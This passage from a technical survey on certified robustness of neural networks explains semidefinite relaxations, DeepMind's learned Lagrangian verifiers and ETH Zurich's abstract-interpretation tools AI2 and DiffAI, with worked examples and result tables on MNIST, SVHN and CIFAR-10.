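The margin is therefore at most 2.41 − 2.7 = −0.29, which certifies the input. Wong and Kolter's bound of 3 was too high to do so. Raghunathan and colleagues note that neither bound is always tighter. At the input (−3, 0), with the same budget, both hidden units are off throughout the box, so S is always 0. The triangle relaxation gives exactly 0 there, but the gradient bound still gives 2.41 because it does not account for which units can switch on.

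### A largest eigenvalue in place of a solver

Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would take too long, so Raghunathan and colleagues, like Wong and Kolter, turn to the dual. Choose any D numbers q₁, …, q_D. The maximum in the relaxation, before the factor of a quarter, is at most:

D · λ⁺(M − diag(q)) + Σ max(q_j, 0)

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or 0 if every eigenvalue is negative. To see why, split M into M − diag(q) and diag(q). The first part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times the total squared length of the vectors, which is at most D. The second contributes at most the sum of the positive q's. The best choice of q gives the optimum of the semidefinite program.

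In the small network, D is 5. If every q is zero, the largest eigenvalue is √6 and the bound on S is 5√6/4, or about 3.06, which is too high for a certificate. If q is instead 2 for the constant, 2 + √2 for t₁ and √2 for each of the other three variables, the largest eigenvalue is zero. The bound is then a quarter of the sum of the q's, which is again 1 + √2.

Training adjusts the q's by gradient descent along with the weights. The objective is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty for each pair of classes, proportional to the dual bound for that pair. The loss pushes the scores apart, and the penalty limits how fast they can change with the input. The slow step is finding the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, for which fast iterative methods exist. Because ten digits make 45 pairs of classes, Raghunathan and colleagues saved time by picking one class at random at each step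 and updating only its nine pairs. They also found that heavier penalties on the pairs that most often decided the worst margin lowered both the attack error and the certified error. At the end of training, the q's gave certificates almost as good as those from solving the semidefinite programs in full.

M depends on the weights but not on the image, so the bound for each pair of classes is the image's margin plus ε times a constant that is the same for every image and every ε. Once training has produced the 45 constants, certifying a new image requires little more than running the network on it and checking that the right class leads each of the others by more than ε times the constant for that pair. Wong and Kolter's method, by contrast, needs a backward pass for each wrong class of each image. The disadvantage of using constants is that they must also hold in regions of the input space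 that contain nothing like a digit, where the network may be much steeper than it is near real images.

### The 35% certificate

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. It misclassified 4.2% of the test images without any attack and had a certified error of 35% at a budget of 0.1. Under the iterative attack of Mądry and colleagues, its error was 15% in their table and 16% in their text. Wong and Kolter's certified error at the same budget was 5.82%, on a convolutional network that the Stanford method could not handle.

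Two simpler bounds were the baselines. The spectral bound multiplies ε√d by the length of v and by the most that W can stretch any vector. The Frobenius bound replaces this stretch factor with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is at least as large. On the small network they limit S to 2.83 and 4 respectively, so neither gives a certificate. The semidefinite bound was the tightest of the three on all five MNIST networks that Raghunathan and colleagues compared. Penalising the two norms in training didn't help much either, since the resulting networks had an error under attack above 35%, the proven maximum for the Stanford network.

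A network of the same design that was trained adversarially, on attacked images, had an attack error of 11%, lower than the Stanford network's, but the semidefinite bound was far too loose to certify it usefully. Computing the bound for a network trained by another method took about 10 minutes per pair of classes, or around eight hours in all.

Wong and Kolter also supplied a network with 500 hidden units, trained with their own linear-programming method. Its attack error was 22%, and their bound gave it a certified error of 26%. On the same architecture, their method therefore had a lower certified error than Stanford's but a higher attack error. Each bound was almost useless on the other group's network. Wong and Kolter's gave a certified error of 99% on the Stanford network, and the Stanford bound gave 93% on theirs.

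Raghunathan and colleagues' network was much less robust than the deeper one that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They attributed most of the difference to having a single hidden layer, since their attack error was only about five points above that of the adversarially trained network of the same size. This is a reasonable inference about attack error, but it does not explain the 20-point gap between the attack error and the certificate's upper bound. The same group later used a better relaxation to show that most of this gap came from looseness in the bound.

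### A relaxation for any depth

With one hidden layer, each term of the gradient contains one activation slope, so multiplying by t makes the expression quadratic. With a second hidden layer, each term contains a slope from both layers, so multiplying by t gives terms with three unknown factors. A matrix of products of two variables cannot represent these terms.

In November 2018 the group stopped bounding the gradient and relaxed the network itself. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe the ReLU exactly with three conditions on a unit's input ẑ and output z:

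z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z(z − ẑ) = 0

The third condition forces z to equal either 0 or ẑ, and the first two make it the larger of the two. The requirement that a pixel x lie between ℓ and u can also be written as a quadratic condition, x² ≤ (ℓ + u)x − ℓu. Each term in these conditions multiplies at most two variables, however many layers the network has, so every input and every hidden value can become a vector as before.

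The third condition now requires the vector for z to be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for z and ẑ. This confines the vector for z to a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of the vector for ẑ. A unit's value is how far its vector extends along e. A long ẑ vector makes the sphere large and lets the value of z become too large, so the relaxation needs limits on the vectors' lengths. Raghunathan and colleagues took these limits from interval bounds on each hidden unit. Without these limits, the certified error was above 90%.

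For a single ReLU, the triangle is the tighter relaxation. The semidefinite program improves on it when there are several units, because their vectors all depend on the same input vectors and cannot rise independently. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the same two hidden units as in the small network. The semidefinite program again gives a bound of 1 + √2, while the linear program gives 3. At (−3, 0), where the gradient bound allowed S to reach 2.41, the semidefinite bound is 1/3, because it depends on the location of the box. The advantage over the triangle can grow with the size of the network. For a network with n inputs, n hidden units and random weights of 1 or −1, the linear program's bound grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n^1.5.

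They tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks trained without it, using 1,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Two networks had one hidden layer of 500 units, and the third was adversarially trained and had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units.

| Network | Attack error | Certified error, new relaxation | Certified error, triangle linear program | Certified error, gradient bound |
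|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Trained with Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarially trained | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The Stanford network from January was much more robust than its own certificate could show. The new relaxation removed 15 of the 20 percentage points between the network's attack error and its certified error. The relaxation also improved slightly on Wong and Kolter's bound for a network trained to make that bound tight. (The figures for that network differ from the 22% and 26% reported in January. A sample of 1,000 images would seldom produce so large a difference, so the weights were probably new.) The adversarially trained network is the most interesting case because neither older method could certify anything useful about it.

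The linear program failed on the January network because about 75% of the hidden units could switch between on and off for a typical image, compared with 20% in the network that Wong and Kolter had trained. Some of the images that the new relaxation left uncertified may be vulnerable to attack. After the attack, the correct class's score still led by an average of 4.5 on certified images, but by only 1.2 on the others.

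The new relaxation again requires a separate calculation for each image, which Raghunathan and colleagues report took about 25 minutes on average on a four-core processor. At that rate, the 10,000 MNIST test images would take nearly six months on one such machine. The group therefore used the relaxation to check finished networks and did not train with it. They left convolutional networks for later because the semidefinite programs would have been too large for existing solvers.

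### When the relaxation is exact

A semidefinite relaxation is exact when its best solution has all the vectors on one line, because the vectors then stand for ordinary numbers. In the small network, the vector for x2 is perpendicular to e, and the bound is 0.41 too high.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved when the relaxation is exact for a restricted version of the attack. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the input, in straight-line distance, that brings the network's final layer of hidden values within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For one hidden unit, Zhang gives a necessary and sufficient condition. For example, if the target is 1 and the unit's input starts at −1, the relaxation is loose when ρ is at least 0.5 but less than 1, and exact otherwise. For a whole hidden layer, the relaxation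 is exact if ρ is small enough compared with the smallest entry of the target and the starting point is not too far away. One of these conditions uses the inverse of WWᵀ, which exists only if the layer has no more units than inputs.

A real attacker wants any output that favours the wrong class, and Zhang's restricted problem matches this goal only in the limit where both ρ and the target go to infinity. The guarantee for small ρ does not carry over to that limit, and Zhang says the relaxation of the unrestricted problem is often loose in practice. With several hidden layers, Zhang found that even the restricted version is usually loose, except in the trivial case where the unchanged image already meets the target.

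### Size and depth since then

Semidefinite programs still take too much computation for most networks of practical size. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at about 10,000 hidden units, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration, because the computation grows roughly with the cube of the network's size. The residual network that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018 had about ten times as many hidden units.

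The relaxation is slow even on small networks. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, ran the November 2018 version on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, trained with a semidefinite penalty. At a budget of 0.1, it certified 86.15% of the images, taking an average of 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor. With one program for each of the nine wrong classes, that is about 37 minutes per program, which roughly matches the 2018 figure if the earlier 25 minutes covered a single class. Their faster relaxation, which keeps only a few selected products between units, took about 19 seconds per image but certified only 52.31%. The plain linear program certified 12.31%. The best compromise used the full semidefinite program only for wrong classes that the faster methods could not rule out. It also used a faster version of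 the semidefinite stage, and certified the same 86.15% in 45 minutes per image.

SDP-CROWN reaches larger networks by replacing the full semidefinite program with linear bounds. It derives a bound for each layer from a semidefinite relaxation, with one extra parameter per layer, and passes these bounds back through the network much as Wong and Kolter did. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 hidden units, it certified 63.5% of the images, taking 73 seconds per image. A leading method of the Wong and Kolter type certified 2.5%, and attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5%. These results are for a different kind of perturbation, in which the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is limited. The allowed inputs therefore form a ball, and SDP-CROWN's advantage comes from not having to enclose that ball in a box. The full semidefinite program was still much tighter where it could run.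 On the smallest MNIST network, it certified 53% of the images, against 32.5% for SDP-CROWN.

Chiu and colleagues had also trained all their test networks to respond only weakly to changes in the input. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that SDP-CROWN becomes much looser without such training. Their successor method, which also concentrates on the ball, tracks the shape of each layer's possible values more closely. On five networks without this training, it raised the share of certified images by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

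Deeper networks pose a separate problem. Solvers for semidefinite programs work reliably only if the feasible set has an interior, meaning some room in every direction around at least one solution. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that this interior vanishes as layers are added. They used tiny networks, with 20 units per layer and images of 5 by 5 pixels, and very high numerical precision. Their solver finished at least 94% of the interior checks for networks of up to eight layers, about a fifth at ten layers and none at sixteen. They suggest that this, more than the computation required, may be why leading verifiers rarely use semidefinite programs. Their remedies, which remove or loosen some of the constraints, solved 88% of the problems that existing methods could not. The upper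 limits on hidden units, which the 2018 relaxation had needed to certify anything useful, were one source of the trouble.

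## DeepMind: Lagrange multipliers, first optimised and then predicted

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and his colleagues at DeepMind published two papers on robustness certificates in spring 2018. The first, in March, verified already-trained networks, and its bound took too long to optimise during training. In May, in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) avoided this slow optimisation by training a second network to predict the Lagrange multipliers on which the bound depends.

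### The search for the largest violation

Both papers treat verification as a search for the largest violation of a property. The property has the form c·x_K + d ≤ 0, where x_K is the list of class scores, and c and d are fixed. For robustness, d is zero and c is chosen so that the left side is the margin, a wrong class's score minus the right one's. The property holds if the maximum of the left side over all allowed inputs is not positive.

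The search is hard because each layer's values depend on those of the layer before, through the equations x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k), where h_k is whatever layer k computes. The DeepMind group drops these equations. In their place it adds to the objective, for each equation, the amount by which the equation fails times a number called a Lagrange multiplier:

c·x_K + d + Σ λ_k·(x_{k+1} − h_k(x_k))

The values in each layer may now vary independently, within lower and upper limits that the method computes beforehand. When the network runs on an allowed input, every equation holds, so the added terms are zero and the expression equals the original left side. The independent values include all these cases and many that the network cannot produce, so the maximum of the new expression is at least the true maximum for any choice of multipliers.

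The new maximum is easy to compute because the expression splits into separate parts. The values x_k appear only in λ_{k−1}·x_k − λ_k·h_k(x_k), and an activation function acts on each unit by itself. So each unit gives a one-variable problem of maximising μz − λh(z) over z between its limits ℓ and u, where μ and λ are given numbers. For a ReLU it is enough to try ℓ, u and 0. In a linear layer, the maximum occurs with each value at one of its limits, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

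The next step is to choose multipliers that make the bound low. The bound is convex in the multipliers, so iterative descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Every step yields a valid bound, so the user can stop when time runs out, or as soon as the bound drops below zero, which completes the certificate. In contrast, an exact verifier that runs out of time often leaves the question open.

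### The small network again

In the small network, z1 and z2 are the values that enter the two hidden units, and each lies between −2 and 2. S is max(0, z1) + max(0, z2), and the equations to relax are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. With one multiplier for each, the expression to maximise is:

max(0, z1) + max(0, z2) + λ1(z1 − x1 − x2) + λ2(z2 − x1 + x2)

If both multipliers are 0, nothing connects the hidden units to the inputs. Each unit reaches 2, and the bound on S is 4.

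If both are −1/2, each unit contributes max(0, z) − z/2, which is at most 1. The inputs contribute (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2, which is just x1 and also at most 1. The bound is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Other choices give valid but higher bounds:

| λ1 | λ2 | Bound on S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −1/2 | 0 | 4 |
| −1/4 | −1/4 | 3.5 |
| −0.45 | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | 6 |

No multipliers bring the bound below 3. This follows from fixing the input at (1, 0) and averaging the expression over two settings of each hidden unit, z = 2 with weight 3/4 and z = −2 with weight 1/4. The average of z is then 1, as the equations require, so the multiplier terms average to zero. The average of max(0, z) is 1.5 for each unit, or 3 in total. The bound is the maximum of the expression, so it can't be below this average. The margin bound is again 0.3, and the method gives no certificate.

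### The same optimum as the linear program

The triangle relaxation also gave 3. This agreement follows from Theorem 2 of the March paper, which shows that, for ReLU networks with the same limits on each unit, the best multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program that Ehlers had built from triangles.

The one-variable problem shows why. For a ReLU, the computer maximises μz − λh over the points (z, h) on the graph of h = max(0, z). Because this expression is linear in z and h, its maximum over the graph is the same as its maximum over the smallest convex region that contains the graph. For a ReLU whose input lies between ℓ and u, that region is the triangle. The DeepMind method never constructs the triangle, but it cannot give a tighter bound than a method that does. The paper proves this more mechanically, by writing out the dual of the linear program and solving for the multiplier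 that belongs to the triangle's upper edge, which gives the same formula.

On ReLU networks, then, the March method could improve on Wong and Kolter's backward pass only where their fixed α had loosened the bound, or where the March method had better limits for the hidden units. Ehlers gets his first limits from interval arithmetic, which gives each unit an independent interval. He then tightens them by minimising and maximising every unit's value over the linear program, with the property under test included as a constraint, and can repeat the process with the improved limits. The DeepMind group also starts from intervals and proposes tightening them by applying its own dual to each hidden unit, again with the option of stopping at any point.

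### Other activations, other inputs, other properties

The DeepMind dual was more general than the linear program. Planet, Ehlers's verifier, handles only activation functions made of straight pieces, and Wong and Kolter derived their bound for ReLUs. The Stanford gradient bound works for smooth functions but only one hidden layer. The DeepMind dual works with any activation function for which the one-variable problem can be solved. For the sigmoid and tanh, two common S-shaped functions, a formula gives the few points where the slope of μz − λh(z) is zero, and the computer compares the expression's values there with its values at the two ends of the interval. For max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, the computer solves one case for each value that might be the largest. For an arbitrary function, the method can cut the interval into pieces and bound the two terms separately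 on each piece, and finer pieces bring the result as close to the true maximum as desired.

The method uses the set of allowed inputs in only one step of computing the bound, when it maximises a linear function over that set. The set doesn't have to be a box or even continuous. If an attacker may change at most k pixels, the method calculates how much each pixel could add alone and sums the k largest amounts. The inputs could also be the links of a graph, each present or absent, where the links present must connect all the nodes without forming a loop. A standard algorithm finds the tree that maximises the function.

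The group tried two properties that go beyond a single image. In the first test, a classifier received two MNIST digits, and the attacker could divide a limited total perturbation between them. The dual bounded how far the sum of the two predicted digits could be from the true sum. In the second, a network predicted each day whether a software project on GitHub would reach more than 40 commits within 250 days, and the attacker could alter its inputs by up to 3% at each time step. The group first used the dual to find which predictions the attacker could force on each day, then combined the days to bound how often the prediction could switch.

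The March paper also identifies a special case in which the exact answer is easy to find. It applies only if the network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and the allowed inputs form a ball instead of a box. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves from the original input to the edge of the ball in that direction, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. If the ball is small enough compared with how steep and how curved the weights make the network, this procedure provably converges to the worst input in the ball. Ordinary gradient attacks work in a similar way but usually come with no such guarantee.

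### What the March method could certify

The dual does not improve on the linear program's optimum for ReLU networks, so the group concentrated its image experiments on sigmoid and tanh networks. It allowed 300 seconds for each combination of test image and wrong class. On MNIST, the certified error nearly matched the attack error for perturbations of up to about 2/255. The Stanford semidefinite bound did much worse in the same comparison, giving a useful result only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units.

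The group then verified deeper, adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It claimed the first non-trivial bounds for CIFAR-10 but admitted that the network was rather poor. Wong and colleagues cite a certified error of 80% for that network at a budget of 2/255, which is not much better than the 90% error of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

The DeepMind group also acknowledged that the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford methods certified MNIST networks at a perturbation budget of 0.1, about thirteen times the budget at which its own bounds were nearly tight. Both methods trained their networks using the same bounds that certified them. To do the same, DeepMind would have had to optimise a set of multipliers for every training image repeatedly as the weights changed.

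### Predicting the multipliers

The best multipliers for one image resemble those for similar images, so a neural network can learn to predict them. Dvijotham and colleagues train two networks together, in what they call predictor-verifier training. The predictor is the classifier. The verifier receives the values in the predictor's layers and the correct label, and outputs the multipliers. Both networks train on the same loss:

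(1 − κ) × classification loss + κ × a penalty that rises with the dual bound

Here κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each gradient step on this loss updates the verifier's weights to tighten the bound, and the predictor's weights to classify better and make the bound easier to satisfy. Both networks are trained to reduce the same loss, unlike an attacker and a defender, whose objectives conflict. Computation that would have optimised the multipliers for one image now improves a verifier used for every image, and a single pass through the verifier produces the multipliers for a new image.

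This works only because the multipliers have no constraints to satisfy. Wong and Kolter's dual variables must obey exact equations from layer to layer, such as ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁. A neural network's predictions are always slightly off, so they would break these equations and the result would not be a valid bound. In the DeepMind dual, a mismatch between neighbouring layers leaves a small coefficient on some hidden value. The method multiplies that coefficient by the hidden value's upper or lower limit and adds the result to the bound. If a verifier for the small network predicted −0.45 and −0.4 instead of −1/2 and −1/2, the bound would be 3.2 instead of 3. Poor predictions can therefore make the bound too loose to give a certificate, but they cannot produce a false certificate.

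Dvijotham and colleagues tried three verifiers:

- The constant verifier has no trainable weights and sets every multiplier to zero.
- The direct verifier predicts each layer's multipliers separately, from that layer's values and the label, using a small network with 200 hidden units.
- The backward-forward verifier passes information from the last layer to the first and then back up before it outputs the multipliers. Its design follows from the form of the bound, in which each term contains the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers. In principle one could minimise such a sum exactly by working backwards through the layers and then forwards, and small networks imitate the two passes.

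### Results on three image sets

The predictor was a convolutional network with the same layer widths as Wong and Kolter's, and Dvijotham and colleagues call the two networks comparable. But the DeepMind network probably had about four times as many hidden units. Its first layer moved its filters one pixel at a time, whereas Wong and Kolter's total of 4,804 hidden units implies steps of two pixels in both convolutional layers.

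Training ran for 90 passes over MNIST, 80 over SVHN and 240 over CIFAR-10, with the budget rising gradually from zero during the first half. In the table, "adversarial training" means the method of Mądry and colleagues applied to the same kind of network.

| Task | ε | Training | Clean error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
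| MNIST | 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

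Predictor-verifier training beat Wong and Kolter's method on all three error rates for both tasks they share. The SVHN comparison is less convincing because DeepMind's ordinarily trained network had a clean error of 6.57%, against 16.01% for Wong and Kolter's, so the two groups' networks or training set-ups differed a great deal even without robust training. On MNIST, DeepMind's 4.44% is nearly the same as the 4.48% that the Carnegie Mellon scaling paper reached that month with Wong and Kolter's original network.

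The predictor-verifier network had a slightly lower attack error than the adversarially trained network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its attack error on SVHN was almost ten percentage points higher. Attack errors alone don't show which network is more robust.

Setting κ to 1, which removes the ordinary classification loss, gave the best results on MNIST and SVHN. The predictor still learns to classify, because the dual bound on the margin can be negative only if the correct class scores highest. On CIFAR-10, Dvijotham and colleagues used κ = 0.5 for the result above. With κ = 1 and the direct verifier, the certified error fell to 70.79% but the clean error rose to 59.38%.

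The trained MNIST network was also quick to verify. With 15 milliseconds per test image, the optimiser from March brought the certified error close to the attack error. The optimiser could not produce useful bounds for adversarially trained convolutional networks, so the group had to use smaller, fully connected networks with an extra penalty on large weights. These still had a higher certified error than the first network for any given verification time.

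### How much the intervals contribute

Predictor-verifier training uses interval arithmetic to compute all its limits on hidden values. To do this quickly, Dvijotham and colleagues store each interval as a centre and a radius. A linear layer with weights W and biases b maps the centre m to Wm + b and the radius r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of the four needed to compute lower and upper limits separately.

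The constant verifier goes further and uses nothing but intervals. With every multiplier at zero, the final bound is just the interval limit on the scores, like the 4 in the small network. Comparing it with the other two verifiers therefore gives a measure of what the multipliers add. The certified errors below all use κ = 1 and the multipliers exactly as the verifier outputs them:

| Task | Constant | Direct | Backward-forward |
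|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.00% | 4.44% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | 45.92% | 42.93% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.21% | 70.79% | 71.36% |

Predicted multipliers helped on every task, most of all on SVHN, where they also cut the clean error from 24.80% to 16.59%. Optimising the multipliers further after training lowered the certified error of the best SVHN network from 41.52% to 37.56%. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the intervals alone came within about 1.5 percentage points of the best verifier. On MNIST they beat the 5.82% achieved by Wong and Kolter, who had dismissed such bounds as not particularly useful. DeepMind later trained networks with interval bounds alone.

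The intervals probably also account for most of the speed. On MNIST, predictor-verifier training matched Wong and Kolter's result in 6 minutes and reached its own best in 20, while their method took five hours on a somewhat slower graphics card. Dvijotham and colleagues estimate a speed-up of about 25 times after allowing for the hardware. That figure must refer to the 6-minute run, since five hours is only 15 times as long as 20 minutes. They give no training times for SVHN or CIFAR-10.

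The DeepMind researchers say the earlier method was slow because it solved an optimisation problem for every training image. Wong and Kolter had already avoided this, and most of their computation went into bounds on the hidden units. DeepMind replaced that calculation with two matrix multiplications per layer, which would have saved the time even without a learned verifier.

### The first certified CIFAR-10 network?

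Dvijotham and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their CIFAR-10 networks are the first verifiably robust ones. If this claim covers certificates of any kind, it conflicts with their own March paper, which had already reported non-trivial bounds on CIFAR-10. The May network was new in that it was trained on its own certificate, and Wong and colleagues published CIFAR-10 networks trained that way in the same month.

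The two groups' results can be compared at only one budget, and only approximately, because DeepMind used 0.03 (about 7.7/255) and Carnegie Mellon used 8/255. DeepMind's network was clearly better, with a certified error of 73.33% and a clean error of 51.36%. The best single Carnegie Mellon network, a much larger residual network, had 78.22% and 71.33%. The small difference in budget is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points in clean error. Carnegie Mellon reported a certified error of 70.95% for its cascade, but that figure is not a strict upper bound.

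At 2/255, where Wong and colleagues had reached 46.11% with a single network, DeepMind's May paper reports no CIFAR-10 result.

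## ETH Zurich: pushing whole regions through the network

Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, which came from program analysis, enclosed all the allowed inputs in a simple shape, pushed the shape through the network one layer at a time, and checked that the right class had the highest score at every point of the final shape. The groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and DeepMind instead started from the attacker's maximisation problem and relaxed it. The ETH group first used its method to verify networks that were already trained, with a tool called AI2, and then to train new ones, with a system called DiffAI.

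### Shapes that contain every possible value

Both systems are based on abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to prove that a program has some property without running it on every input. A neural network is a program with far too many inputs to try. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of an 8 in which an attacker may brighten 84 pixels, which allows more than 10^1154 different images in 64-bit arithmetic.

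Abstraction replaces a set of points with a shape that contains them all and that a computer can store compactly. Concretisation goes the other way, from the stored description to the full set of points in the shape. A family of such shapes is an abstract domain. For every operation f in the program, the analyst also needs an abstract transformer, f#, which turns one shape a into another. The transformer is sound if the new shape contains everything that f can produce from the points in the old one:

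f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a))

Here γ(a) is the set of points in a.

Soundness carries over from layer to layer. If the first shape contains every allowed image, a sound transformer for the first layer gives a shape that contains every possible output of that layer for those images. The second layer's transformer starts from that shape, and so on up to the scores. Proving soundness for matrix multiplication and for ReLU therefore proves it for every network built from the two, however deep. As with the other groups' relaxations, the shapes may also include points that no allowed image produces, and later layers carry these along.

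How many extra points get in depends on the domain. Gehr and colleagues take four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and compute y1 = 2x1 − x2 for each. The results are −1, 1, −1 and 2. Suppose the goal is to prove that y1 is never below −2. The smallest box around the four points lets x1 run from 0 to 2 and x2 from 1 to 3 independently, so y1 could be as low as −3 and the proof fails. A zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of error terms between −1 and 1, can do better because its coordinates may share error terms:

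x1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2

x2 = 2 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e3

The term e1 appears in both lines and partly cancels in the subtraction. This gives y1 = 0.5e1 + e2 − 0.5e3, which is never below −2. General polyhedra fit the points even more closely but take far more computation.

### AI2: verifying finished networks

AI2 treats fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers as matrix multiplications combined with case distinctions. For each ReLU unit in turn, it cuts the shape where the unit's input is zero, leaves the positive part unchanged, sets the unit to zero in the other part, and encloses the two results in a single new shape. Both cutting and merging usually add points, because part of a zonotope is seldom a zonotope itself. To reduce these extra points, the user can let AI2 keep up to a fixed number of separate zonotopes before it has to merge any.

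Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 against an attacker who can brighten any pixel already within δ of full brightness, independently of the others, but cannot change any other pixel. This attacker is much weaker than one who may change every pixel by up to ε, so the results are not comparable with the other groups' certified errors. The tests used ten images per data set and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, which gave 60 properties to prove for each network.

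The choice of domain made a large difference. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, 43 with zonotopes and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same design, it proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. Polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks. (Gehr and colleagues write that every network reached at least 90% test accuracy, which is hard to believe of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, some of which had only 60 hidden units.)

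Reluplex, the exact verifier from Stanford, had an hour for each of the 60 properties on the nine-layer MNIST network and proved none of them. It found counterexamples to some, which AI2 cannot do. On a network with six layers of 200 units, Reluplex proved 3 properties and AI2 proved 57. AI2 also handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, which Reluplex did not support. AI2 took at most a minute and a half per property on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 one.

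The group also used AI2 to compare defences. For each of 20 random images, it drew a line from the image in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack and searched for the longest stretch that AI2 could prove safe. The average length was 0.026 on an undefended convolutional network. The single-step adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it to 0.031, the ensemble version of Tramèr and colleagues to 0.042, and the iterative version of Mądry and colleagues to 0.209. The iterative version gave the longest stretch on all 20 images. These proofs cover only one direction of attack, which is a tiny part of the box around each image. The lengths depend on how easy each network is to analyse as well as how robust it is. In a summary of the work, Gehr and colleagues noted that defences differ significantly in how easy they make a network to verify.

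### DiffAI: training on the output region

DiffAI directly trains networks to be easy to verify. AI2 was poorly suited to this because it processes ReLUs one after another, and a graphics card is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. Training also requires the derivative of the final shape with respect to every weight. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, therefore introduced transformers that treat each hidden unit separately, without cutting or merging. They use simple arithmetic, so a graphics card can apply them to a whole layer in parallel and standard training software can differentiate them.

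The domain that covers all of DiffAI's shapes is the hybrid zonotope, which Goubault and Putot had introduced in 2008. It has a centre C, a list B of private errors, and a matrix E of shared errors. The value of unit i is:

Cᵢ + Bᵢβᵢ + Σⱼ Eᵢⱼeⱼ

Every β and every e lies between −1 and 1. Each βᵢ applies only to unit i, while all units share the e's. If E is empty, the shape is a box and the method is plain interval arithmetic. If B is zero, the shape is an ordinary zonotope.

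A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes the three parts as follows:

C → WC + b

B → |W|B

E → WE

When E is empty, this is the centre-and-radius rule from DeepMind's May paper. Papers on certified training, such as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), still use it. Private errors add up in full, which makes intervals loose. Shared errors keep their signs and can cancel, but each requires pushing another vector through the network. A box needs two vectors, one for the centre and one for the errors, while a zonotope with one shared error for every MNIST pixel needs nearly 800.

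DiffAI computes its loss from the shape at the output. Each margin is a linear function of the scores, so its upper limit over the shape is the margin at the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of the remaining error coefficients. DiffAI puts these limits into a hinge loss, which is zero when the right class leads by enough throughout the shape and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Like the other groups' training losses, this is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Lowering it either moves the shape away from the wrong classes or shrinks it.

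### Four ways to handle a ReLU

DiffAI's transformers differ in how they treat an undecided unit, with input ẑ and pre-activation bounds ℓ and u.

zBox forgets how the unit depends on the input and keeps only the range of its output, from 0 to u:

z = u/2 + (u/2)β

zDiag keeps the dependence in full and adds enough private error to cover the ReLU. The output of a ReLU exceeds its input by at least 0 and at most −ℓ, so:

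z = ẑ − ℓ/2 − (ℓ/2)β

On a graph of output against input, both rules enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram with two vertical sides. The other two sides are flat for zBox and rise at 45 degrees for zDiag. The zBox parallelogram has the smaller area when the input range extends further below zero than above it, and the zDiag one does when the range extends further above. zSwitch selects between the two rules for each unit, and zSmooth takes a weighted average of them.

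In the small network, the inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the two hidden units receive e1 + e2 and e1 − e2, each with ℓ = −2 and u = 2 as before.

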